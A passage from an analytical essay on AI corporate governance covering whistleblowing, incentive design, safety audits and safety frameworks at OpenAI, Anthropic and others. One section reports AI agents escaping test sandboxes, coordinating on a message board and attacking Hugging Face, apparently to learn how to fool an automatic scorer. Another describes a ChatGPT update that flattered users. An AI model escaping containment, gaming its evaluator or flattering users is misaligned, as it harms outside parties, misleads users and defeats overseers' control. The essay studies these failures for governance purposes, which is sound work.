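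*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic. It starts with the race to make money from AI that followed ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Microsoft invested $10bn in OpenAI within a few months, and Anthropic raised comparably large sums. Companies that need this much money and compete for scarce researchers depend on investors and staff who expect a return. These groups can pull a company towards profit without changing its charter, as Microsoft and OpenAI's staff did.

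In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) raise the opposite objection to the same structures. They worry that guardians will have too much power, because OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from investors and then let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to give up. According to the abstract on LexBlog, such guardians had existed only once before, at Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Fried and Reiter conclude that the guardians there harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission.

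The warning deserves weight because the people who choose the guardians are not the people the mission should benefit, and the public cannot vote a bad trustee out. But it rests on only one precedent, and an ice cream company is a poor guide to how much authority guardians should have over a product that could cause a catastrophe. If the harm falls mostly on outsiders, a guardian who costs investors some money may be doing the job properly. In the invented example, a guardian who forced the firm to run the test would cost shareholders $0.4bn but leave the public as a whole $2bn better off.

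Recent behaviour does not settle the dispute either. OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026 and Anthropic delayed one in November, which suggests that drift has limits. In both cases, though, the company's management announced the decision, so neither shows a guardian overruling executives who wanted to go ahead. Two of OpenAI's founders, Elon Musk and Altman, have also fought over its mission in court. Gadinis (2026) observes in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* that they framed their quarrel in terms of charitable purpose and directors' duties, rather than taking it to Congress or the public. Few members of the public could have brought such a case, which is a weakness of relying on corporate law to protect them.

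### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, AI agents running on OpenAI's models got out of their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff from the evaluator METR investigated with a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

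People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks before the incident. The earliest known warning came months before it, when two employees emailed top executives. They worried that staff were not properly monitoring the newest models during testing, according to a New York Times report in Business Standard, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

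OpenAI described the later signs in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in its technical report, which Sabin (2026) summarised in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July response |
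| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 5 July | Agents' activity had knocked out an internal service | The security team repaired and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping test runs and, a day later, connected the activity to Hugging Face |

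The attack on Hugging Face began around 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July, three days before an alert led OpenAI to discover its own part in the attack.

This history contains two different failures. The team that saw the message board in May had information that the July responders lacked, and a better reporting procedure might have fixed that. A clearer procedure would not have helped with the second failure, because the two employees' emails did reach executives with the power to act. Those executives were weighing a delay they could see against an accident that might never happen, much as the managers of the invented firm do when they skip the test.

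Hindsight may make the executives look worse than they were. Leaders of a fast-growing company hear many warnings, and reporters write about the ones that came true. The emails' exact wording is not public, so outsiders can't tell how specific the warnings were. But OpenAI's own review supports the employees' general point. The company already had tools that scan a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running them on these tests. OpenAI concluded that the tools' current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

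Other accounts suggest that the emails were not an isolated case. Five people told Reuters that some staff had raised security concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Independent researchers told the New York Times that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports of security flaws. OpenAI responded that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to the summary in The Straits Times' edition of the same report (2026).

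*OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (凤凰网, 2026), which relays New York Times reporting, cites employees who said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions. They said the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved. A chief executive can reasonably delegate security, but if one of the people deciding about it also wants the model released on time, the board needs another way to hear about disagreements over security.

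The on-call staff of 27 June faced a smaller version of the executives' choice. Someone who halts a test needlessly causes a delay that colleagues will notice, whereas someone who lets it run will usually face no consequences. OpenAI has since said that it expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Stopping should now be less of a personal risk, because responders have to justify continuing instead. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who must respond to an alert, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

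The company reorganised its safety staff at about the same time. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that a spokesperson denied the team had been disbanded and said that its research leaders all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Having a single head makes it clear who is responsible, but a warning may go no further if that person discounts it.

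Outsiders still know much less about OpenAI's decisions than about its agents' behaviour. METR's investigators spent six days on site and read the agents' messages and reasoning in detail, but their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes and the earlier incidents during training. Senator Blumenthal's office complained in a letter (2026) that OpenAI had dictated the terms. OpenAI said that its Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The account of who knew what in May therefore comes from the organisation with the most reason to present it favourably. The two employees' emails became public only because the New York Times saw them.

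### Why staff stay silent

An employee who warns of a danger bears most of the cost and receives little of the benefit. The employee described earlier holds $4m of shares in the invented firm. If a warning has a 1% chance of persuading the firm to run the test, that chance is worth $20m to the public. If speaking up also carries a 10% chance of forfeiting the shares, the employee should expect to lose $400,000 by doing it, and would gain no money even if the warning succeeded.

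OpenAI's exit agreements made this risk explicit. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that the company had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and said that the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman apologised and said that he had not known about the equity clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company then released former employees from the promise.

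An agreement like this can keep former staff quiet even if the company never takes their equity, because the fear of losing it may be enough. Outsiders then cannot tell whether silent former staff are afraid or satisfied.

The following month, thirteen people, most of them current or former OpenAI staff, called in an open letter for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They argued that AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns and that existing law gave such people too little protection, as The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reported. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, but releasing a poorly tested model may be legal. The signatories wanted companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, set up anonymous channels to boards, regulators and independent experts, and tolerate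 public disclosure if those channels failed.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets duties on safety frameworks and incident reports and gives AI staff some whistleblower protection. A frontier developer may not punish an employee for reporting, or prevent them from reporting, a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe what they report but does not have to be right. If a report contributed to a later punishment, the employer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee without the report.

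The largest developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the person who made each report monthly, and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. This gives the board information that executives do not filter, but it would often arrive too late. At OpenAI, about six weeks passed between the first signs in late May and the start of the July attack, so a quarterly report could easily have arrived after the damage.

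SB 53 has other gaps:

- It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who stumbles on a problem must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which concerns suspected breaches of law.
- A catastrophic risk means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1bn of damage, in a single incident. An employee who sees that monitoring is weak may struggle to connect it to harm on that scale.
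- The employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with authority over the matter. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list.

Federal law offers less protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover contractors as well as employees, in every state. It would protect people who report security vulnerabilities or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, whether or not the conduct was illegal, and would stop companies from making staff sign these rights away. Anthropic's staff also gained protection when the company listed its shares, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids listed companies from punishing employees who report fraud on shareholders. But this protects staff who report a safety problem only if the company has also misled investors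 about it.

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in 2024. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that none of the other six companies it assessed had published their full policies. SB 53 requires large developers to have a channel for reporting concerns, but not to publish the policy behind it. Publishing it would take little effort and would let job candidates and regulators check who receives a report and whether that person can stop a release.

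### Dismissals and their effect on others

Publishing a policy does not guarantee that people will use it. In early October 2026 OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and shown a pattern of misconduct. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quoted the company's reason as a "breach of trust".

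The three dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three wrote that the company had granted this access for recruiting and that its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni had been working on commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning readable and, according to the letter, had discussed this work with board members and senior executives. All three denied leaking to the press.

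Earlier dismissals at OpenAI left outsiders with the same difficulty. Aschenbrenner said the company fired him in 2024 after he gave the board a memo about poor security, while the company said it fired him for leaking information. *OpenAI #8*, a blog post, recounts his version and stresses that it is only one side of the story. In January 2026 a safety executive lost her job after opposing the release of erotic content on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

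A company that wanted to punish a critic would probably cite a breach of confidentiality or some other misconduct, but an employee who had really broken the rules would also have good reason to claim retaliation. Outsiders cannot settle such cases from the two sides' statements. SB 53's burden of proof matters because it makes the employer produce evidence in court once the employee has shown a connection between the criticism and the punishment.

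The remaining staff will respond to what they believe happened. Korbak and colleagues argued that if conduct that was normal last month can now get someone fired, everyone has to guess what is allowed. Cautious people will then say less than they safely could, and some of what they withhold will be useful. This could happen without any intention to silence anyone, even after three fully justified dismissals, if the company won't explain them.

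Employees are safer speaking out together than alone. Korbak and colleagues mention Pacing the Frontier, a petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees. Dismissing 394 people would harm a company far more than dismissing three, and staff acting together, as they did to restore Altman in 2023, could in principle delay a release. Public warnings can also reach legislators directly. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that members of Congress called for new rules in September 2026 after an Anthropic researcher spoke publicly about AI escaping human control. But petitions and public statements suit broad concerns better than a specific flaw in an unreleased model, which an employee usually cannot describe without revealing confidential information.

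Staff who find a specific flaw need to be able to report it to someone who may lawfully hear the details, understands them, and can pause the work within hours. A director on a safety committee could fill that role if employees can reach the committee without going through their managers. An outside evaluator with access to the company's systems could also fill it, provided that the company has put in writing what its staff may say. Korbak's letter described OpenAI as still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. An employee whose company has not settled its policies should get written permission before discussing the details.

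## Choosing what to measure

A safety committee or regulator that can stop a release still needs evidence for that decision. Much of what makes a model safe is hard to measure, so overseers tend to rely on things they can count or read, such as test scores, reported incidents and published commitments. This gives the people they oversee a reason to concentrate on those things.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) illustrates the problem with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills in the tests, and preferred a fixed salary. An economist who models teaching as a single task cannot explain the critics' position, because in that model extra effort always goes into the same task.

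### Two tasks and one measure

Suppose an agent divides effort between two tasks, and the principal can measure only the first, with noise of variance σ². The principal pays α for each unit of measured performance. The best reward is then

α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂·*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)).

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the value to the principal of a little more effort on each task, and *r* measures how much the agent dislikes risk. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ measure how steeply the marginal cost of effort on each task rises with effort on that task, and *C*₁₂ measures how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is the effort the agent withdraws from the second task for each extra unit on the first.

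If the tasks do not compete, *C*₁₂ is zero and only risk reduces the reward, as in the single-task formula given earlier. If each extra hour on the measured task takes half an hour from the other, and both tasks are worth the same, the formula's numerator halves. At that same rate, if the unmeasured task is worth more than twice as much as the measured one, the best reward is negative, and the principal would gain by discouraging the task it can measure. When effort moves between the tasks hour for hour and the principal needs both done, the best reward is zero, however accurate the measure.

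Holmstrom and Milgrom used this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. A homeowner can check the date but not how attentive the builder was. If inattention would ruin the job, a flat fee is best, even for a builder who does not mind risk. This works only if the builder will do some careful work without a bonus, which is safer to assume of a conscientious engineer than of a company.

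The invented firm shows when a stronger incentive backfires. Suppose that half of its 2% accident risk comes from criminals misusing the model, which a regulator can test for, and half from the model escaping the firm's control, which nobody can test for. Each $0.5bn spent on one of these risks cuts that risk to a quarter, so $1bn split evenly brings the total down to 0.5%, as before. The regulator now charges the firm $1.2bn for each percentage point of misuse risk that its tests reveal. The result depends on whether the firm has a fixed safety budget of $1bn or can spend whatever it likes:

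| Invented firm | Misuse risk (tested) | Loss-of-control risk (untested) | Total risk | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, no charge | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.5% | $1bn |
| Fixed budget, with charge | 0.125% | 0.5% | 0.625% | $1.25bn |
| Free to choose, no charge | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.8% | $3.6bn |
| Free to choose, with charge | 0.23% | 0.9% | 1.13% | $2.3bn |

With a fixed budget, the charge leads the firm to move $250m from the untested risk to the tested one. The regulator's figures improve by half, but the public becomes less safe. If the firm can choose its budget, it raises its spending from $75m to about $575m, leaves its spending on the untested risk unchanged, and the public gains. A fixed budget probably better describes the weeks before a release, when a company can't quickly find more safety researchers. Over several years it can hire them, which strengthens the case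 for rewarding what is measurable.

### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its standard tests of the model's behaviour had "generally looked good". It had also run an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with other users', and the group with the new version seemed to like it.

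They were also more likely to come back every day, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for the product team.

In training, OpenAI had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, a theoretical paper from 2026, applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to cases like this, with the AI system as the agent and its designer as the principal.

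Before a launch, OpenAI's in-house experts also talk to the model at length, which the company calls a "vibe check". Some of them said that this version "felt" slightly off. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the company overruled a specific warning and not just a vague unease.

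OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its launch checks, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Managers therefore had to weigh good numbers against an impression, and they went with the numbers. The company later said this was "the wrong call". After complaints from users, it began withdrawing the update on 28 April. But it went back to a version from March, which Altman also considered too sycophantic, because it wanted to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

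Users are the principals here, and their own feedback was the misleading measure. They can tell at once whether an answer is pleasant, but may need months to find out whether it was good advice. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A larger A/B test of the same kind would have estimated more precisely how much users enjoy flattery, without measuring whether the advice was good.

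OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less validating, and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better at detecting mental health problems. But OpenAI kept the commercial measure. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

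Daily use is reasonable to track, but a board cannot conclude from rising use that users are doing well. OpenAI's spokesperson said that people come back because ChatGPT is useful, which must often be true. However, when OpenAI and MIT studied 981 people over a month, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study does not show that heavy use harms anyone, because lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more.

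### Moving effort out of an auditor's view

OpenAI seems to have been misled by its own measures. By contrast, a developer facing an outside auditor may understand the auditor's measures very well and plan around them. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models this for audits that use personal data, such as a check on whether a screening system wrongly flags some groups more than others. The auditor sees only statistics with random noise added, to protect the people in the data. A fixed "privacy budget" limits how much the statistics can reveal in total, so the auditor can measure one harm more accurately only by measuring another less accurately.

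The game runs in this order:

1. A regulator or data holder fixes the total privacy budget.
2. The auditor announces how it will divide that budget, and its capacity for follow-up investigations, among the different harms.
3. The developer sees the plan and decides how much effort to put into reducing each harm.
4. A trusted service releases the noisy statistics, and the auditor follows up as announced.

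Each harm *j* has an exposure score η*ⱼ*, which is its share of follow-up capacity multiplied by how informative its statistic is. The developer minimises the sum of η*ⱼgⱼ* plus the cost of its efforts to reduce harm, where *gⱼ* is the harm that remains after those efforts. The auditor wants to minimise the sum of *wⱼ*(1 − η*ⱼ*)*gⱼ*, where *wⱼ* is how much society cares about the harm. The auditor therefore worries most about serious harms with low exposure scores, which the developer has the least reason to reduce.

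The developer therefore moves effort from the less exposed harms to the more exposed ones. Burnat and Davidson considered a simple case in which the developer uses its whole budget on two harms that differ only in exposure and importance, and the less exposed harm is at least as important as the other. They proved that the shift then gives a strictly worse result on the auditor's objective than an equal split of effort would. In other cases, the shift can make the result better or worse.

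An auditor who expects the shift can use it. In one of their examples, three harms each start at size 1, and society cares three times as much about the first as about each of the others. If the auditor treats all three alike, the developer reduces each to 0.84. If the auditor gives the first harm 60% of the follow-up and 80% of the privacy budget, the developer reduces it to 0.69 and the others only to 0.95. Total harm, weighted by importance, is then about 5% lower than under equal treatment. The people who suffer the other two harms are worse off, though, so someone has to defend the weights in public.

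The paper's experiments are simulations, and nobody has shown that real developers respond to audit plans this way. But the logic doesn't depend on privacy. An auditor who employs ten specialists in cyberattacks and one in biology creates the same uneven exposure, which a developer can see from the staff list.

### What safety frameworks let outsiders measure

Outsiders who cannot run tests can at least read what companies say they will do. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, the Emirati company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. The Canadian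 company Cohere came last with 8%.

They also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion:

| Area | Median company | Best company | Every best practice combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
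| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Companies could triple the median score, to 54%, by adopting commitments that competitors have already made in writing, so they can hardly call those commitments impossible. But even a framework that combined them all would miss almost half of the benchmark. The shortfall in governance looks mostly like reluctance, since other industries have long had risk officers and internal auditors. Setting limits on risk is harder, and Stelling and colleagues suggested that good methods for it may not exist yet.

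These scores have several limitations. Stelling and colleagues did the study at SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped write the framework of G42, which came third. They scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, not the February 2026 version, which dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%, because it also counted things like published research. Most importantly, the scores measure whether a commitment appears in a document, so a company could set a threshold far too high and still earn credit for having one. The next section considers whether companies keep their promises.

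If customers and regulators start to care about a published score, companies also have an incentive to raise it, and the cheapest way to do that is to hire a good writer.

### Vague thresholds

To check whether a company has kept to a threshold in its framework, an outsider needs to know what the company measures, what result would trigger its safeguards, and how well the safeguards have to work. Most frameworks leave at least one of these unspecified. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on numerical capability thresholds, and many use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful. None scored above 10% on numerical standards for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

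Suppose the invented firm promises to keep the risk of an accident "acceptable". It could spend $75m, leave the risk at 1.8% and truthfully say it had kept its promise, just as it could if the risk were 0.5%. Even an accurate measurement could not prove it wrong, because the promise does not rule out any level of risk. If the firm had promised to stay below 1% on a named test, an evaluator could catch it breaking that promise.

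Making a policy partly precise doesn't solve this problem. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't specify an acceptable probability of such harm. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so an unchanged Meta model could fall below the threshold if a competitor released a similarly dangerous one. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones, though it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

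Thresholds can also become vaguer over time. Google DeepMind once defined one threshold as speeding up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The next version compared progress with "historical rates" and dropped the example. An outsider can't tell whether the company had learned that the old figure was poor or had just given itself more discretion.

Companies have respectable reasons to be vague. The science is young, and a company that commits to a bad number may end up following it. With a precise threshold, staff also know exactly which score to stay under, which brings back the teachers' problem. But vagueness lowers a company's legal risk too. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1m when a large developer violates its own framework, and wording such as "may consider" is harder to violate than a precise commitment. A regulator that wants checkable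 promises will probably have to specify some of the thresholds itself.

### Remedies and their costs

An overseer can respond by measuring more things, but how much this helps depends on how it combines the results. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tests a developer would have to include in its model's training to top a leaderboard. On a suite of 24 reasoning tasks, a typical model needed 13 if the leaderboard used a plain average, but 22 if it ranked models by the average share of rivals they beat on each task. On an exam with 57 subjects, the figures were 16 and about 45.

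Rankings are of little use to a safety regulator, since the safest of several dangerous models may still be dangerous. Averages are also a problem, because a high score on one test can hide a terrible score on another. The regulator could instead set a separate pass mark for each test, but this would create false alarms. If each of 20 independent tests wrongly fails a safe model 5% of the time, a safe model will fail at least one of them 64% of the time.

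Noise is also a reason to give measures different weights. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) adapts Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI benchmarks. For a single test item, the best weight is *xw*/(*x* + *rs*), where *w* is the item's value to society, *x* is how easily a lab can improve on it, *s* is the noise in the result and *r* is the lab's dislike of risk. If *rs* equals *x*, the item should count for half its value. The paper applies the model to ordinary benchmarks, judging value by what workers want from AI, and explicitly leaves safety out. The formula is awkward for a safety regulator because it discounts noisy tests, and tests for rare and catastrophic behaviour are likely to be both the most valuable and the noisiest. More tests of the same behaviour would reduce the noise but cost more.

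Hidden or rotating tests address the planning that Burnat and Davidson describe, because their developer can shift its effort only if it has seen the audit plan. Suppose the regulator in the invented example learned to test for loss of control as well, and tossed a coin to decide which risk to test after the firm had committed its fixed budget. The firm would go back to an even split, and the total risk would return to 0.5%. The regulator would have to be competent at both tests, though it would use only one. Secrecy also stops independent experts from finding mistakes in a test, and it fails if anyone who handles the test leaks it. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave her class answers to a statewide exam to improve her own rating. Hidden or rotating tests also don't help with a risk that nobody knows how to test for.

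Another approach is to review the whole organisation, including how it makes decisions and who can overrule whom. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes audits in which outsiders check a company's safety claims, systems and practices with deep access to non-public information. A reviewer with that access could have asked OpenAI's testers what felt wrong about the April update, or noticed that the invented firm had moved half of its loss-of-control budget to misuse. Such reviews are expensive, expose trade secrets and depend on the reviewer's judgement, which a company can dispute more easily than a number. They can also end up checking only whether a company followed its procedures. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised roughly annual outside reviews but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

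The remaining option is to reward measured results less. This needs no administration, and it is the right choice when the unmeasured work is essential and people will do some of it anyway. If they won't, the result is less safety work. Removing the charge on the invented firm would reduce the total risk if the firm's budget were fixed, but would raise it from 1.13% to 1.8% if the firm could choose how much to spend.

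Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, and give strong incentives only for the first. An AI company could pay its product staff for growth in users while paying the people who approve launches a flat salary. But someone would still have to settle disagreements between the two groups. At OpenAI in April 2025, the people who judged the model's tone were already a separate team, and they lost the argument to the team that had numbers to support its case.

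## Checking whether companies keep their safety promises

Suppose the invented firm announces that it will run the $1bn test before every release. The announcement is free and doesn't change the firm's incentives, because the test still costs the firm $0.4bn more than it saves. If nobody can find out whether the firm ran the test, or nobody will penalize it for skipping the test, the firm profits most by making the promise and breaking it.

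Reputation can make the promise hold if the firm faces the same choice every year. Let *V* be the yearly value of the business it wins because customers trust it, and *c* the net yearly cost of keeping its word. Each time it breaks its word, outsiders find out with probability *q*, and then nobody trusts it again. A dollar next year is worth δ dollars today. The firm keeps its promise if

*V* ≥ *c* · [1 + (1 − δ)/(δ*q*)].

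With *c* at $0.4bn and δ at 0.9, trust must be worth at least $0.44bn a year for a company to keep its promise if outsiders always find out when it is broken. Trust must be worth $0.84bn a year if they find out one time in ten, and $4.8bn if they find out one time in a hundred. If they never find out, no amount of trust is enough, so reputation cannot replace checking.

It also depends on how much the firm cares about later years. If the firm thought the race was nearly over and valued next year's money half as much as this year's, the one-in-ten case would require $4.4bn a year instead of $0.84bn.

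### What companies disclosed about their 2023 promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, help people identify AI-generated content, report publicly on their models, study risks to society, and apply AI to major social problems. The White House set no penalties and created no way to monitor the results.

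Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and judged all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, journalism and outside analysis did not count.

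OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. Apple, which had signed the commitments only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. The top six companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven companies scored zero in this area, and the other five averaged only about 50%.

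A zero means that the search found no adequate public evidence, which doesn't prove that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Publishing details of how a company protects its model weights might also help someone steal them. Some of the eleven companies hardly develop models.

A company's silence is still weak evidence that it has not kept a promise, because a company that could easily prove it had kept its word would usually want to. This inference is fairly strong for a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws, which only works if outsiders know about it, but much weaker for a programme to catch spies among the staff.

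The scores can also overstate how well a company keeps its promises, since a published policy may earn a point even if staff ignore it. They don't show that the promises changed anything either, because OpenAI might have tested its models anyway. Wang and colleagues recommended more precise commitments, tailored to what each company does, and suggested that signatories report after six months on what they had done.

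The original wording, from July 2023, also left a large gap because it covered only models more powerful than the industry's current best. A company that stayed just behind the leader could release model after model that the commitments didn't cover. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model.

### The Summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of what companies do and relies more on judgement. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies, using evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. The reviewers chose their own weights. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual grades confidential. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face.

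| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | F |
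| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which lobbies for AI regulation. Companies also get credit for answering the institute's survey, and four of the nine did not answer it. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises developers who publish their models' weights and leave safety controls to the businesses that use them.

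The companies' ranking is probably more reliable than their grades. SaferAI's scores for framework texts, described earlier, also put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but a panel with different standards could have passed or failed almost every company.

### Retreat from promises to pause

One of the index's findings depends less on the reviewers' standards. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. The companies' documents support this more clearly for some of the four than for others.

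Anthropic is the clearest case, because its February 2026 policy dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Google DeepMind argued similarly in its 2025 framework that some protections do society little good unless all the leading developers adopt them, and said it might not adopt them unless the others did. Meta's "uniquely enable" condition, mentioned earlier, has a similar effect.

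OpenAI weakened its pledge but did not abandon it. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that in April 2025 the company allowed itself to "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. But OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, still required safeguards during the development of any model that reached Critical, the highest risk level, whether or not the company planned to release it.

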